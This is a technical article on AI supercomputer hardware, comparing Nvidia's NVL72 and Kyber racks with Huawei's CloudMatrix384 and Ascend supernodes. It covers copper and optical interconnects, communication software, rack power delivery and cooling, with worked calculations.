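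In a supernode, each Blackwell GPU sends 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, or 7.2 terabits, enough to fill 4.5 such modules. The switch end of the links needs the same number, so 72 GPUs would need 648 modules drawing 19 kilowatts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave almost the same figure in 2024, saying that optics would have taken 20 kilowatts in a rack that uses 120. At $1,000 each, the modules would also add about $650,000 to the price of the rack.

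Modules bring more faults too, because lasers wear out and dirt gets into the connectors. Nvidia had already met these problems with a 256-GPU machine, announced in 2022, that used optical links and two tiers of switches. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports that Nvidia never put the machine into production because the optics and the second tier made it cost too much, use too much power and fail too often.

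### Nvidia's single tier of copper

The GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs with 18 NVLink ports each, and every port carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction. The rack also has 18 NVSwitch chips with 72 ports each. Every GPU connects one port to every switch chip, which makes 72 × 18 = 1,296 links. Each link uses four pairs of wires, two for each direction, so the rack contains 5,184 pairs. The switches sit in the middle of the rack to keep the cables short.

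Any GPU can reach any other through one switch chip, and it can spread a large transfer over all 18 switch chips. The network is also non-blocking, so all GPUs can send at full speed at once, as long as no GPU is sent more than its own links can carry. Programmers can therefore place work on the 72 GPUs without worrying about which ones are neighbours.

Nvidia usually gives NVLink bandwidth as the total of both directions. By that measure, each Blackwell GPU has 1.8 terabytes a second and the rack has 130. The next generation, Rubin, doubles this to 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU and 260 per rack, still over copper. Plug-in optics at 19 picojoules per bit would use nearly 39 kilowatts to provide the Rubin rack's bandwidth.

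This layout stops at 72 GPUs because each switch chip has 72 ports. A larger domain needs switch chips with more ports, less bandwidth in the connections to each GPU, or a second tier of switches. Every GPU must also be close enough to connect over copper. Nvidia's planned Kyber rack is designed partly for this purpose and replaces the cables with a circuit board called a midplane.

### CloudMatrix384's two tiers

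Huawei chose the second tier. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes a machine with 48 nodes, each a server containing eight Ascend 910C accelerators, four CPUs and seven first-level switch chips. The eight accelerators in a node have 16 dies in total. Each die has seven UnifiedBus transceivers, enough for one link to each switch chip in the node, so each switch chip serves all 16 dies.

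Each first-level chip then has 16 links going up to the second level, which consists of seven separate networks, or sub-planes, one for each of the seven first-level chips in a node. Every sub-plane has 16 switch chips with 48 ports each, one port for every node. Both ends of the connection give the same number of links:

- from the nodes: 48 nodes × 7 switch chips × 16 links = 5,376
- from the second level: 7 sub-planes × 16 switch chips × 48 ports = 5,376

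Each first-level chip therefore has 16 links down to the accelerators and 16 up to the rest of the machine. Because the two counts are equal and every second-level chip has a direct link to every node, the network is non-blocking for the accelerators. The count leaves out the CPUs, which connect to the same switch chips, but *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* states that a node's links to the second level match its whole internal UnifiedBus capacity.

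Each accelerator has a rated bandwidth of nearly 400 gigabytes a second in each direction, or about 28 gigabytes a second for each of its 14 links. Data passes through one switch chip to reach another accelerator in the same node and through three to reach one in a different node.

The larger domain needs many switch chips. CloudMatrix384 has 448 for its 384 accelerators, with 336 at the first level and 112 at the second. Nvidia's rack needs one for every four GPUs, partly because an NVSwitch chip can pass 3.6 terabytes a second in each direction, compared with about 1.3 for one of Huawei's second-level chips.

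The longer distances also rule out copper cables. Patel and colleagues estimated that the machine uses 6,912 optical modules rated at 400 gigabits a second, most of them for the scale-up network. The link count supports this. The 5,376 links have two ends each, so if each module serves two links, they need 5,376 modules, or 14 per accelerator. That leaves 1,536 modules, or four per accelerator, for the scale-out network.

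These modules are linear-drive, a plug-in type with no DSP, so the transmitters and receivers in the switch chips have to correct the signal. Omitting the DSP saves roughly half the module's power and some delay, but it leaves less margin for error, so engineers have to tune the chip, board and module to one another. Huawei makes the switch chips and has decades of experience with optical networks, so it was well placed to do this. Patel and colleagues add that China has plenty of electricity, which makes the power used by optics easier to accept there.

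The arrangement has worked well enough for Huawei to sell it widely. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the company said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes.

### Moving the optics closer to the chip

Engineers can also shorten the electrical path by moving the optical converter closer to the chip. Near-packaged optics put it on the circuit board beside the chip, a few centimetres away in Huawei's design, according to *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. Co-packaged optics put the converter inside the chip's package.

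The shorter path needs less power to drive and degrades the signal less, so the converter can work without a DSP. But a fault in a co-packaged converter can put an expensive switch chip out of service, while a near-packaged converter remains a separate part. Nvidia and Broadcom, an American maker of network chips, have both released co-packaged switches for scale-out networks. James (2026) reports in *Near-packaged optics (NPO) gains ground as the industry hedges* that analysts see near-packaged optics as an interim step but expect them to sell in volume until the end of the decade.

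Huawei presented its near-packaged converter, Hi-ONE, in September 2026. Its 36 lanes each carry 200 gigabits a second, for a total of 7.2 terabits, as much as nine 800-gigabit plug-in modules. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* compares it with Broadcom's co-packaged converter, which carries 6.4 terabits. Hi-ONE has a built-in laser, whereas many rival designs keep the laser outside, away from the chip's heat.

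The Ascend 960 supernode, with up to 4,096 accelerators, will be the first machine to use Hi-ONE. *华为副董事长汪涛：发布全球首个NPO技术超节点昇腾960* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 plug-in modules, each running at 800 gigabits a second, and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 11.5 watts per replaced module, or 134 watts per accelerator.

The figure of 48,000 replaced modules fits the hardware better than TechNode's 40,000, which would raise the saving to about 14 watts per module. The 5,500 Hi-ONE units carry 7.2 terabits a second each, or 39,600 in total. Plug-in modules would carry 38,400 terabits a second if there were 48,000 of them, but only 32,000 if there were 40,000.

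Huawei doesn't give Hi-ONE's energy per bit, but its other claims allow an estimate. LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Unveils the Industry's First NPO Optical Engine* (2026), a copy of the company's press release, puts the power saving from leaving out the DSP at about 66%. If the 11.5-watt saving is 66% of a plug-in module's power, the module draws about 17 watts, or 22 picojoules per bit, and Hi-ONE uses about 7 picojoules per bit. This assumes that Huawei used the same type of plug-in module for both comparisons.

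| Type of link | Picojoules per bit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain copper cable | 0 | The cable needs no power of its own |
| Plug-in module with DSP | 19–22 | Nvidia's 30 watts for 1.6 terabits a second; Huawei's implied figure |
| Linear-drive plug-in module | About 10 | Roughly 8 watts for a typical 800-gigabit module |
| Near-packaged, linear-drive | About 7 | Implied by Huawei's claims for Hi-ONE |
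| Co-packaged | 6–7 | Nvidia's 9 watts for 1.6 terabits a second; Broadcom's 5.5 watts for 800 gigabits |

These are mostly vendors' figures, and they leave out the chips' own transmitters and receivers, which copper links also need. The difference between near-packaged and co-packaged is too small to mean much. But the gap between the second and third rows is large, which suggests that most of the saving comes from removing the DSP. Moving the converter makes it easier to remove the DSP at 200 gigabits a second per lane.

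Near-packaged parts from different manufacturers do not yet fit together, which 陈 gives as one reason for their high cost. In May 2026 the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry standards body, took up a proposal from Huawei and others for a 12.8-terabit module. More than 20 Chinese companies and research bodies followed in July with a shared specification, OPEN NPO (Li (2026), *Huawei joins China Mobile, Baidu to build China's first NPO optical interconnect*).

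### The Ascend 960 supernode

Huawei calls its design rule "copper near, light far". Inside the Ascend 960 supernode's cabinets, the accelerator boards plug directly into the switch boards at right angles, without cables. This keeps the copper paths short enough to run at full speed, and Hi-ONE handles the longer connections. Huawei says the whole machine has a peak of 8 EFLOPS in FP8, or about 2 PFLOPS per accelerator, and a round-trip delay as low as 2 microseconds.

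This machine is not on sale yet. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* (董, 2026) reports that an air-cooled version will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth. The 4,096-chip design is fully liquid-cooled, so the later date probably applies to the full-sized machine. The size could also change. Huawei announced the previous generation, the Atlas 950, with up to 8,192 chips, but the working machine it exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024.

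Huawei cites its own simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster as evidence for such large domains. In the simulation, building the cluster from 4,000-chip supernodes instead of eight-chip servers multiplied utilisation by 2.75. 林 points out that no third party has verified this result. It is also hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement that communication can take more than 40% of training time in a cluster of this size. If the share were 40%, removing all communication would multiply utilisation by only 1.67. For a 2.75-fold gain, communication would have to take at least 64% of the time, or the supernodes would have to save time in some other way.

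### Layouts with fewer switches

Google avoids most of the switching in its TPU accelerator machines by linking each chip to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. The ends of every row connect to each other, which turns the grid into a torus. The chips pass on each other's data, so the machine needs no switch chips to direct messages.

Google assembles the torus from cubes of 64 chips, four along each edge, with electrical links inside the cube. Only the links that leave the cube's six faces use fibre. Each face has 16 of them, so a cube has 96 optical connections, or 1.5 per chip.

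The fibres lead to optical circuit switches, in which small mirrors steer each beam of light into the fibre of another cube. The switches don't convert the light into an electrical signal, so they use little power and can stay in service when link speeds rise. They take milliseconds to change a connection, which is far too slow for directing individual messages, so operators use them to set the size and shape of a torus before a job starts, or to replace a failed cube. For TPU v4, an earlier generation, Google put the optical parts at less than 5% of the machine's cost and 3% of its power.

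Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, connects up to 9,216 chips this way. Google announced the eighth generation in April 2026, and its training chip, TPU 8t, keeps the torus and extends it to 9,600 chips.

The weakness of a torus is that messages may have to cross many links. If the 4,096 chips in a 16×16×16 torus all send data evenly to one another, the average message travels four steps in each dimension, or 12 in total. Each step uses capacity on another link, so at most a twelfth of the combined link bandwidth can carry new data. Software can avoid this problem for most tensor- and data-parallel traffic by arranging it as exchanges between neighbours. That is harder with expert parallelism, because a token's experts may be anywhere in the group.

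Google seems to agree that the torus suits some workloads better than others. TPU 8i, its eighth-generation chip for running trained models, uses a different layout called Boardfly. Google says this reduces the longest path between any two of 1,024 chips from 16 steps to seven.

UB-Mesh, a layout Huawei has proposed for its supernodes, has more direct links than a torus. Huawei describes it as a full mesh at several levels, with direct connections between chips on a board, between boards and between racks. It grows in steps of 64 chips, up to 8,192.

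Suppose those 64 chips sit on eight boards of eight. Wiring every chip to all 63 others would take 2,016 links. If each chip connects only to the seven others on its own board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards, the network needs 448 links. Any chip can then reach any other in at most two steps, and most of the links are short enough for copper.

But each chip's bandwidth is now divided among 14 links. If the division is equal, a transfer between two chips gets only a fourteenth of the total unless software routes some of the data through other chips. In an NVL72 rack, the same transfer can use all of a GPU's bandwidth. UB-Mesh therefore depends on software that places heavy traffic carefully. Huawei's engineers estimated in 2025 that it would be about twice as cost-efficient as a conventional switched network, but this depends on the traffic they assumed.

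### Reading another chip's memory

UnifiedBus makes direct memory access possible by putting all the HBM in CloudMatrix384 into one physical address space. Before the first access, the chip that owns a block of memory issues a handle for it. The chip that will access the block imports the handle, reserves a range of its own virtual addresses (the ones that programs use) and maps this range to the remote memory. An ordinary load or store instruction to one of these addresses then goes over the links to the chip that owns the memory.

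On a scale-out network, the owner of the memory has to lock it in place, register it with a network card and send a key and an address to every chip that needs access. *StrataCL*, a paper from Peking University, Huawei and other institutions, found the UnifiedBus procedure nine times faster on average.

Even so, communication software often doesn't take advantage of direct access. Huawei's standard library, HCCL, copies data from the program's memory into its own buffer, sends it, and copies it out again at the other end. When each of *N* participants collects a block of *M* bytes from every participant, the extra copying comes to (*N* + 1) × *M* bytes per participant, or 264 megabytes for 32 participants with 8-megabyte blocks.

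That copying takes HBM bandwidth away from the model. In a training run of DeepSeek V3.2 on 512 dies, calculations that overlapped with HCCL's transfers slowed by 25%, compared with 13% under a version of HCCL that skips the copies. But this version requires the program to reserve shared memory in advance, which wastes some of it. In a text generation test, it wasted 1.6 gigabytes per die, which forced the operators to use smaller batches.

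*StrataCL* avoids both overheads by preparing memory for remote access in the background, as soon as a program allocates it. In the text-generation test, at least 2.6 seconds passed between allocation and first use, which was more than enough time to prepare the memory. Each block of memory also has the same virtual address on every chip, so programs don't need to translate addresses before a transfer.

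### Rated and achieved bandwidth

Direct access does not make all memory equally close. *StrataCL* gives these measurements for transfers in one direction on CloudMatrix384:

| Location of the other die | Delay (microseconds) | Bandwidth (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Same accelerator | 0.2 | 210 |
| Same node | 0.7 | 170 |
| Different node | 2.1 | 150 |

The rating of nearly 400 gigabytes a second is for a whole accelerator, which has two dies. The paper's other tests count each die as a separate participant. If the transfer tests do too, the relevant rating is about 200 gigabytes a second, and transfers reach 85% of that within a node and 75% between nodes.

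Bandwidth was 12% lower between nodes than within one, and the delay was 1.4 microseconds longer. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* claims that bandwidth falls by less than 3% and delay rises by less than 1 microsecond. Huawei engineers contributed to both papers, so the difference probably comes from the test methods, and the higher bandwidth may require more favourable conditions.

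Delay can reduce bandwidth unless a die requests new data before the earlier data arrives. The amount of data in transit equals bandwidth times delay, which at the measured speeds is 119 kilobytes within a node and 315 between nodes. A die needs 24 of its 48 vector cores to keep enough requests going to reach 95% of peak bandwidth, and those cores are then unavailable for the model's calculations. *StrataCL* can instead hand the transfers to a separate copying engine, which makes them about 9% slower but frees more than 95% of the core time.

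Real exchanges achieve less than simple transfers, since many dies send at once and have to wait for one another. The *StrataCL* team tested expert traffic on 32 dies in two nodes, with batches of 4,096 tokens, 7,168 numbers per token and eight experts for each. They ran it in one mode designed for high throughput and another for low delay. As a comparison, they used DeepSeek's library, DeepEP, on 400-gigabit InfiniBand. The results are in gigabytes a second:

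| Exchange | DeepEP on InfiniBand | Huawei's standard software | Same, without extra copies | StrataCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the experts, high throughput | 61 | 98 | 106 | 130 |
| Back from the experts, high throughput | 61 | 85 | 93 | 121 |
| To the experts, low delay | 50 | 61 | 82 | 107 |
| Back from the experts, low delay | 55 | 68 | 79 | 108 |

Huawei's standard software achieves 31% to 49% of the rated 200 gigabytes a second per die, and *StrataCL* achieves 54% to 65%. In the low-delay mode, the standard software on UnifiedBus is only about a fifth faster than DeepEP on InfiniBand, although UnifiedBus links have a much higher rated speed. Three of DeepEP's four results exceed the 50 gigabytes a second of a single network card, probably because some of its traffic stays inside a server.

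Part of *StrataCL*'s gain comes from dividing the work better among cores. Otherwise, cores that handle transfers for busy experts or distant dies finish late. Assigning transfers by both size and distance reduced the gap between the fastest and slowest cores from about 43% to within 5%.

The best pattern of exchange also depends on the amount of data. Software for slower networks often passes data round a ring of chips, which takes many steps, with a wait at each. On CloudMatrix384, having every die read directly from all the others was up to 4.5 times as fast as the ring for blocks of 64 kilobytes. Above 16 megabytes the ring was faster, because so many direct reads at once congested the links. For large blocks, the copy-free version of HCCL was about 6% faster than *StrataCL*, which uses direct reads.

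In complete workloads, *StrataCL* raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's text-generation throughput on 192 dies by up to 1.9 times and shortened the DeepSeek V3.2 training step by a factor of up to 1.4. Huawei helped write the library and supplied the main software it was compared with, so another team might find a smaller gain. But each comparison used the same chips, links and switches, and customers had had CloudMatrix384 for more than a year before the paper appeared.

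## Building the rack and supplying power

Copper links have a short reach, so Nvidia must fit all 72 GPUs of a supernode, and the switch chips that connect them, into one cabinet. An operator can't spread the machine across a room to reduce the load on the floor or the power feed, so each generation concentrates more power in the same space.

An ordinary server rack draws about 10 kilowatts. The GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts, and their successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, draws 180 to 220, according to the SemiAnalysis study *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

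### Inside a Vera Rubin rack

The rack is 2.3 metres tall, 1.2 metres deep and only 0.6 metres wide. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the specification from one of the companies that build it, lists these main parts:

| Part | Number | Contents or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 18 | Four Rubin GPUs and two Vera CPUs each |
| Switch tray | 9 | Four NVSwitch chips each |
| Cable cartridge | 4 | Copper links between compute and switch trays |
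| Power shelf | 4 | Up to 110 kilowatts of direct current each |
| Busbar | 1 | Copper bar that carries power to every tray |

Nvidia redesigned the compute tray mainly to remove its internal cables. Chu and colleagues report that these cables were the main point of failure when factories assembled GB200 and GB300 racks. Workers could easily scratch a cable or damage its end while fitting it into a crowded tray. In the new tray, separate modules for the processors, network cards, power and management plug into a circuit board across the middle. Huang said this cut assembly time from two hours to five minutes.

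The change makes signals harder to carry, because circuit-board tracks lose more of a signal than cables do. Nvidia's engineers moved the network cards to the front of the tray, beside the sockets for the optical modules, which gives the fastest signals, at 200 gigabits a second per lane, the shortest path. Slower signals, at 64 gigabits a second, cross about half a metre of circuit board between the processors and the network cards. Even these need smoother copper and better insulation than the previous generation used, and the rack contains about 2.3 times as much high-grade circuit board as a GB300. Chu and colleagues expect faster assembly and fewer faulty trays to save more than the extra material costs.

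Cables still connect the trays to one another. The four cartridges at the back of the rack form a spine of about 5,000 copper cables totalling more than two miles (Roach, 2026, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*), an average of about 65 centimetres per cable.

Rubin's doubled NVLink bandwidth would normally require twice as many cables. Nvidia avoided this by sending data both ways over each pair of wires at once. Each receiver picks up the incoming signal combined with the outgoing signal from its own end, so it subtracts a copy of the outgoing signal to recover the incoming one. The copy has to match very closely, and a slight timing error can break the link. Chu and colleagues still consider this better than a spine of 10,000 cables, since the 5,000 in Blackwell racks had already caused reliability problems.

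The rack weighs about 4,000 pounds, or 1.8 tonnes, according to the trade website Hashrate Index, and a headline on the Russian news site ServerNews gives the weight of Dell's version as two tonnes. The lower figure comes to 2.5 tonnes per square metre of the rack's footprint, about ten times what office floors typically support. The aisles around a rack share the load, but an operator may still have to strengthen the floor of an older building.

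The GPUs account for about three-quarters of the rack's power. At their highest setting, the 72 GPUs draw up to 2,300 watts each, for a total of 166 of the rack's 220 kilowatts. Operators can limit them to 1,800 watts each. The higher setting raises the rack's power by a fifth but its performance by much less, so an operator with a fixed power supply may get more work done by running more racks at the lower setting.

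Each processor board has 4,800 watts for its two GPUs and one CPU. When the GPUs run at full power, only 200 watts remain for the CPU, but the board can shift more power to the CPU when the GPUs need less. The four power shelves can supply 440 kilowatts, twice the rack's maximum load. Chu and colleagues describe this as having one spare shelf, but by these figures two shelves could fail without forcing the rack to slow down.

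Customers can already buy this machine, which Nvidia lists as in full production. ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026) reports that the server maker Supermicro began shipping it in late September, after Dell had delivered its first racks. In October Nvidia gave its rack and compute-tray designs to the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. In *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*, Dotson (2026) quotes an Nvidia manager who considers the speed of manufacturing and deployment the industry's real bottleneck. Shared designs could speed up both by letting more suppliers make parts that fit.

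### Huawei's Ascend 950 cabinet

Huawei connects its cabinets with optical fibre, but it packs nearly as many accelerators into each cabinet as Nvidia does. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) describes the Ascend 950 supernode that Huawei exhibited in Shanghai in July 2026. Each cabinet holds 64 NPUs and 16 CPUs on separate removable boards called blades. The exhibited machine had 16 of these cabinets, and the maximum configuration of 8,192 NPUs would need 128.

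The blades connect to the switch boards at right angles, as in the Ascend 960 supernode. If one set of boards stands upright at the front of a cabinet and another lies flat at the back, each front board's edge crosses each back board's edge once, and a connector at each crossing can join the two boards. With 16 boards in front and eight behind, for example, 128 connectors would replace a bundle of cables.

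Huawei describes the cabinet as having no internal cables, and 陶 adds that it has no backplane, the large circuit board that normally connects the other boards in a cabinet. A signal therefore crosses only two boards and the connector between them. Technicians have no cables to route or damage, and they can pull out a faulty blade without disturbing the others.

This arrangement has its own difficulties. Every connector must line up precisely with its partner, and signals have to travel along circuit-board tracks to reach the right crossing. The layout of each set of boards also depends on the other, so changing the number of switch boards requires new compute boards.

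Huawei offers a separate air-cooled supernode, the Atlas 850E, for customers whose buildings lack liquid cooling. It fits standard racks and has up to 96 NPUs.

### Kyber and its circuit board

Nvidia plans to double the number of GPUs in a rack with Kyber, the design it intends for its Rubin Ultra chips. The version it showed in March 2026 has two compute chassis, each with 18 upright sleds, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Each sled has four GPUs, for a total of 144. Switch blades behind the sleds connect the two chassis, so all 144 GPUs can form one scale-up domain.

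A cable spine would be hard to build at this size. In *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, 龙 cites a technical analysis estimating that it would need more than 20,000 cables and add over 30% to the weight. The cable count is plausible if each cable carries data in only one direction. Blackwell needs 72 pairs of wires per GPU, so Rubin's doubled bandwidth would require 144 pairs per GPU, or 144 × 144 = 20,736 pairs for 144 GPUs. Rubin's two-way signalling would reduce this to about 10,400, which is still twice as many as in today's rack.

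Kyber replaces the spine with a midplane, a circuit board that stands upright between the sleds and the switch blades. Both plug straight into it, and the tracks inside the board take the place of cables. The Vera Rubin compute tray also has a midplane, but it carries signals at 64 gigabits a second per lane, while Kyber's has to handle 448.

The analysis that 龙 cites describes a 78-layer board made by pressing together three 26-layer boards. Its tracks are at most 25 micrometres wide, about a third as wide as a human hair. The insulation combines a top-grade laminate with quartz cloth and PTFE, the material in non-stick pans, to limit signal loss. The source of this analysis is unclear, so the exact figures may not match Nvidia's final design.

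A board like this is difficult to make. Tracks so close together can interfere with one another, and the vertical connections between layers reflect part of a fast signal. Quartz cloth has low losses but is hard to process, which Chu and colleagues say lowers the share of usable boards. Nvidia was considering replacing it even in the much simpler Vera Rubin boards.

Each added layer raises the risk of a defective board. If a factory made each layer correctly 99% of the time, 77% of its 26-layer boards would be good but only 46% of its 78-layer boards. Testing the three parts before pressing them together would help, but the factory could still ruin the whole board by misaligning them. A faulty cable cartridge is also much cheaper to replace than a midplane that connects to dozens of sleds.

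On 6 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. It said that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint", as quoted in The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). It also said that Nvidia had cancelled a substitute called NVL72x2, which would have joined two current racks back to back with copper. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* reports that cloud companies objected to NVL72x2's odd layout and to the work of operating it.

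Nvidia has also announced the NVL576, which enlarges the domain by linking eight racks through co-packaged optics in the switches. But SemiAnalysis expects this machine to arrive late or in small numbers too. It concluded that Nvidia had no proven way to give Rubin Ultra a larger scale-up domain, which could help AMD and Google. According to 龙, SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the version of Rubin Ultra with four compute dies. A Kyber rack with the remaining two-die version would have about half the computing power.

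Nvidia denied the delay, saying "Our roadmap is intact" (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). That statement gives no date for Kyber, and it could be true even if the rack was delayed, as long as Rubin Ultra chips went on sale in the current type of rack in 2027. Huang used the same words a week later while promising large deliveries of Vera Rubin, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that he did not address the reported Kyber delay.

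SemiAnalysis's account is specific and fits the difficulty of the board, but the news reports all trace back to the same few posts. In *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026), suppliers in Taiwan said the problem was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip plans or market position. The designs Nvidia shared in October were for the Vera Rubin rack, so they don't settle the matter either. Kyber was due in 2027, so the first firm evidence will be whether customers receive it that year.

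Even if SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia can still sell more of its current racks, but it would lose the larger domain, which matters most for big mixture-of-experts models at mid-range speeds per user. Kyber suggests that copper is limited by how difficult it is to manufacture the connections, as well as by how far it can carry a signal. Doubling the number of GPUs in a rack at least doubles the number of high-speed connections, and they must all work in almost the same space.

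### Why 50 volts is running out

Electric power is voltage times current, so a rack with a fixed voltage needs more current whenever its power rises. Current racks distribute power at about 50 volts. At that voltage, 145 kilowatts, slightly more than a GB300 rack draws, requires

145,000 watts ÷ 50 volts = 2,900 amperes

Chu and colleagues give the same rating for the busbar in Blackwell racks. A 220-kilowatt Vera Rubin rack needs 4,400 amperes, and its busbar can carry 5,000. In 2025, Nvidia gave a figure of 600 kilowatts for an early Kyber rack design, which would need 12,000 amperes.

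The heat a copper bar produces is proportional to its resistance and the square of the current. If the busbar stayed the same size, raising the current from 2,900 to 12,000 amperes would produce 17 times as much heat. Designers can make the bar thicker, which lowers its resistance, or cool it better. Vera Rubin's busbar has liquid cooling, partly because the rack no longer has fans to blow air over it.

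The table shows how much copper thicker bars would need at 2 amperes per square millimetre, a common rule for copper bars without liquid cooling. The figures are for two 2-metre bars, one for each direction of the current.

| Rack power | Voltage | Current | Copper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 kilowatts | 50 volts | 2,900 amperes | 52 kilograms |
| 145 kilowatts | 800 volts | 181 amperes | 3 kilograms |
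| 600 kilowatts | 50 volts | 12,000 amperes | 215 kilograms |
| 600 kilowatts | 800 volts | 750 amperes | 13 kilograms |

These are rough upper estimates, because the current falls along the bar as each tray draws its share, so a designer could make the ends thinner. That doesn't affect the ratio between the estimates for the two voltages. At 800 volts, a rack needs a sixteenth of the current, so the designer can use a sixteenth of the copper and still lose only a sixteenth as much power in it.

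Power shelves take up space too. Each 110-kilowatt shelf in the Vera Rubin rack is as tall as three trays. A 600-kilowatt rack with the same twofold reserve would need 11 shelves, which would fill 33 of the roughly 48 slots in a rack of this height and leave too few for the current design's 27 compute and switch trays. Converting alternating to direct current in a separate power rack frees this space, and a higher voltage makes it practical to carry the power from there.

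The chips run at about 1 volt, so the supply voltage is reduced in stages. In a Vera Rubin rack, the power shelves convert alternating current at 415 to 480 volts into direct current at 50 volts. Converters on the processor board reduce this to 12 volts, and others close to the chips reduce it to about 1 volt.

Engineers try to keep the voltage high until the last few centimetres before the processor. In Blackwell trays, a separate board converted the supply to 12 volts and sent it to the processors. Vera Rubin sends 50 volts directly to the processor board, which cuts the current needed to deliver the board's 4,800 watts from 400 amperes to 96. Chu and colleagues calculate that this reduces losses in the same conductors by a factor of 17.

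An 800-volt supply extends this principle to the whole rack, but only if the trays have their own 800-volt converters. Vera Rubin's trays accept only 50 volts. Customers can pair the rack with an 800-volt power rack, but they then need additional converters inside the Vera Rubin rack to lower the voltage. This saves copper between the two racks but not in the busbar, which still has to carry up to 4,400 amperes.

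The higher voltage also brings new risks. Workers can handle 50-volt equipment fairly safely, but 800 volts can kill. Breaking a circuit can also create an electric arc. Alternating current drops to zero many times a second, which helps put the arc out, but direct current doesn't, so it needs special breakers and connectors. The industry has not agreed on one arrangement. Nvidia specifies a single 800-volt supply, while the Open Compute Project uses one conductor at plus 400 volts and another at minus 400. Both provide 800 volts between conductors, but equipment designed for one may not work with the other.

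Nvidia demonstrated 800-volt power in its laboratory in July 2026. According to a second-hand report on Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, SemiAnalysis expects large shipments of 800-volt systems only in 2028, with 400-volt systems growing from 2026. That timing would fit a delay to Kyber, since a 600-kilowatt rack needs 800 volts much more than a 220-kilowatt one does.

### Smoothing the load

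A training cluster can strain its power supply even when its average demand is well within the limit. The chips all compute at the same time, and then many of them wait while they exchange results. Their power use drops during the wait and jumps when the next calculation starts. These swings add up across the cluster, whereas in a building with many kinds of servers they would mostly cancel out.

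If a Vera Rubin rack repeatedly draws 220 kilowatts for 0.8 seconds while computing, then 100 kilowatts for 0.2 seconds while waiting, its demand changes by 120 kilowatts twice a second. If 500 such racks, with 36,000 GPUs in total, run in step, their demand changes by 60 megawatts, as much as a small power station produces. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that power demand swung by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of GPUs paused or resumed together. Generators cannot follow such rapid changes, so the grid's voltage and frequency can waver, and a grid operator may refuse to connect a site that causes such swings.

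Energy storage in the rack can fill in the dips. The average demand in this example is

0.8 × 220 + 0.2 × 100 = 196 kilowatts

If the rack draws this amount steadily, its storage has to supply the other 24 kilowatts during the 0.8 seconds of computing. That is 19 kilojoules, about a third of the energy in a phone battery. The storage then recharges during the wait, when the rack draws 96 kilowatts more than the chips need.

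Capacitors suit this job because they can charge and discharge very quickly millions of times, which would wear out most batteries. Each power supply in a Vera Rubin shelf has its own capacitors. Nvidia calls the system Intelligent Power Smoothing. Its datasheet does not list how much energy the system stores or how large a power swing it can absorb.

Longer interruptions need much more storage. If the same job paused for 30 seconds to save its progress, the rack would have to absorb 96 kilowatts throughout to keep its demand steady. That is 2.9 megajoules, 150 times as much as in the shorter cycle, and an amount suited to batteries. Some operators therefore put batteries and larger capacitor units in a neighbouring rack. Chu and colleagues report that Meta may combine them with network switches there and connect them to the GPU rack through horizontal 50-volt busbars.

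Operators can also use software to level the load, by making the chips ramp up gradually or run useless calculations while they wait. In the example, keeping the rack at 220 kilowatts throughout would use 12% more energy than the work requires. Storage avoids most of that waste. It also lowers the peak that the grid connection has to supply, so a site with a fixed connection could run up to 12% more racks if the storage can cover every swing.

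## Removing the heat

Nearly all the electricity a rack uses turns into heat. A rack drawing 145 kilowatts, slightly more than a GB300, gives off as much heat as about 70 electric room heaters, and the cooling system has to carry it away as fast as the chips produce it. The amount of coolant this takes follows from a heat balance:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy that warms one kilogram of a substance by one degree. It is about 4,190 joules for water and 1,005 for air. If water warms by 10 °C on its way through the rack, it has to flow at

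145,000 ÷ (4,190 × 10) = 3.5 kilograms a second

or about 210 litres a minute. Air that warms by 15 °C has to flow at

145,000 ÷ (1,005 × 15) = 9.6 kilograms a second

A cubic metre of air weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so the rack needs 8 cubic metres of air a second, about 2,300 times the volume of the water. The water fits through a pipe 5 centimetres wide at less than 2 metres a second. The air would have to move at nearly 6 metres a second if the whole front of the rack were open, and faster still because servers block part of it.

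Air also takes more power to move. A fan or pump needs power equal to the volume it moves per second times the pressure it adds, divided by its efficiency. With plausible pressures of 500 pascals for fans and 150,000 for pumps, and 50% efficiency for both, the fans need 8 kilowatts and the pumps about 1. Pressure rises with roughly the square of the flow, so pushing twice as much air through the same servers could take eight times the power.

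### From the chip to the outdoor air

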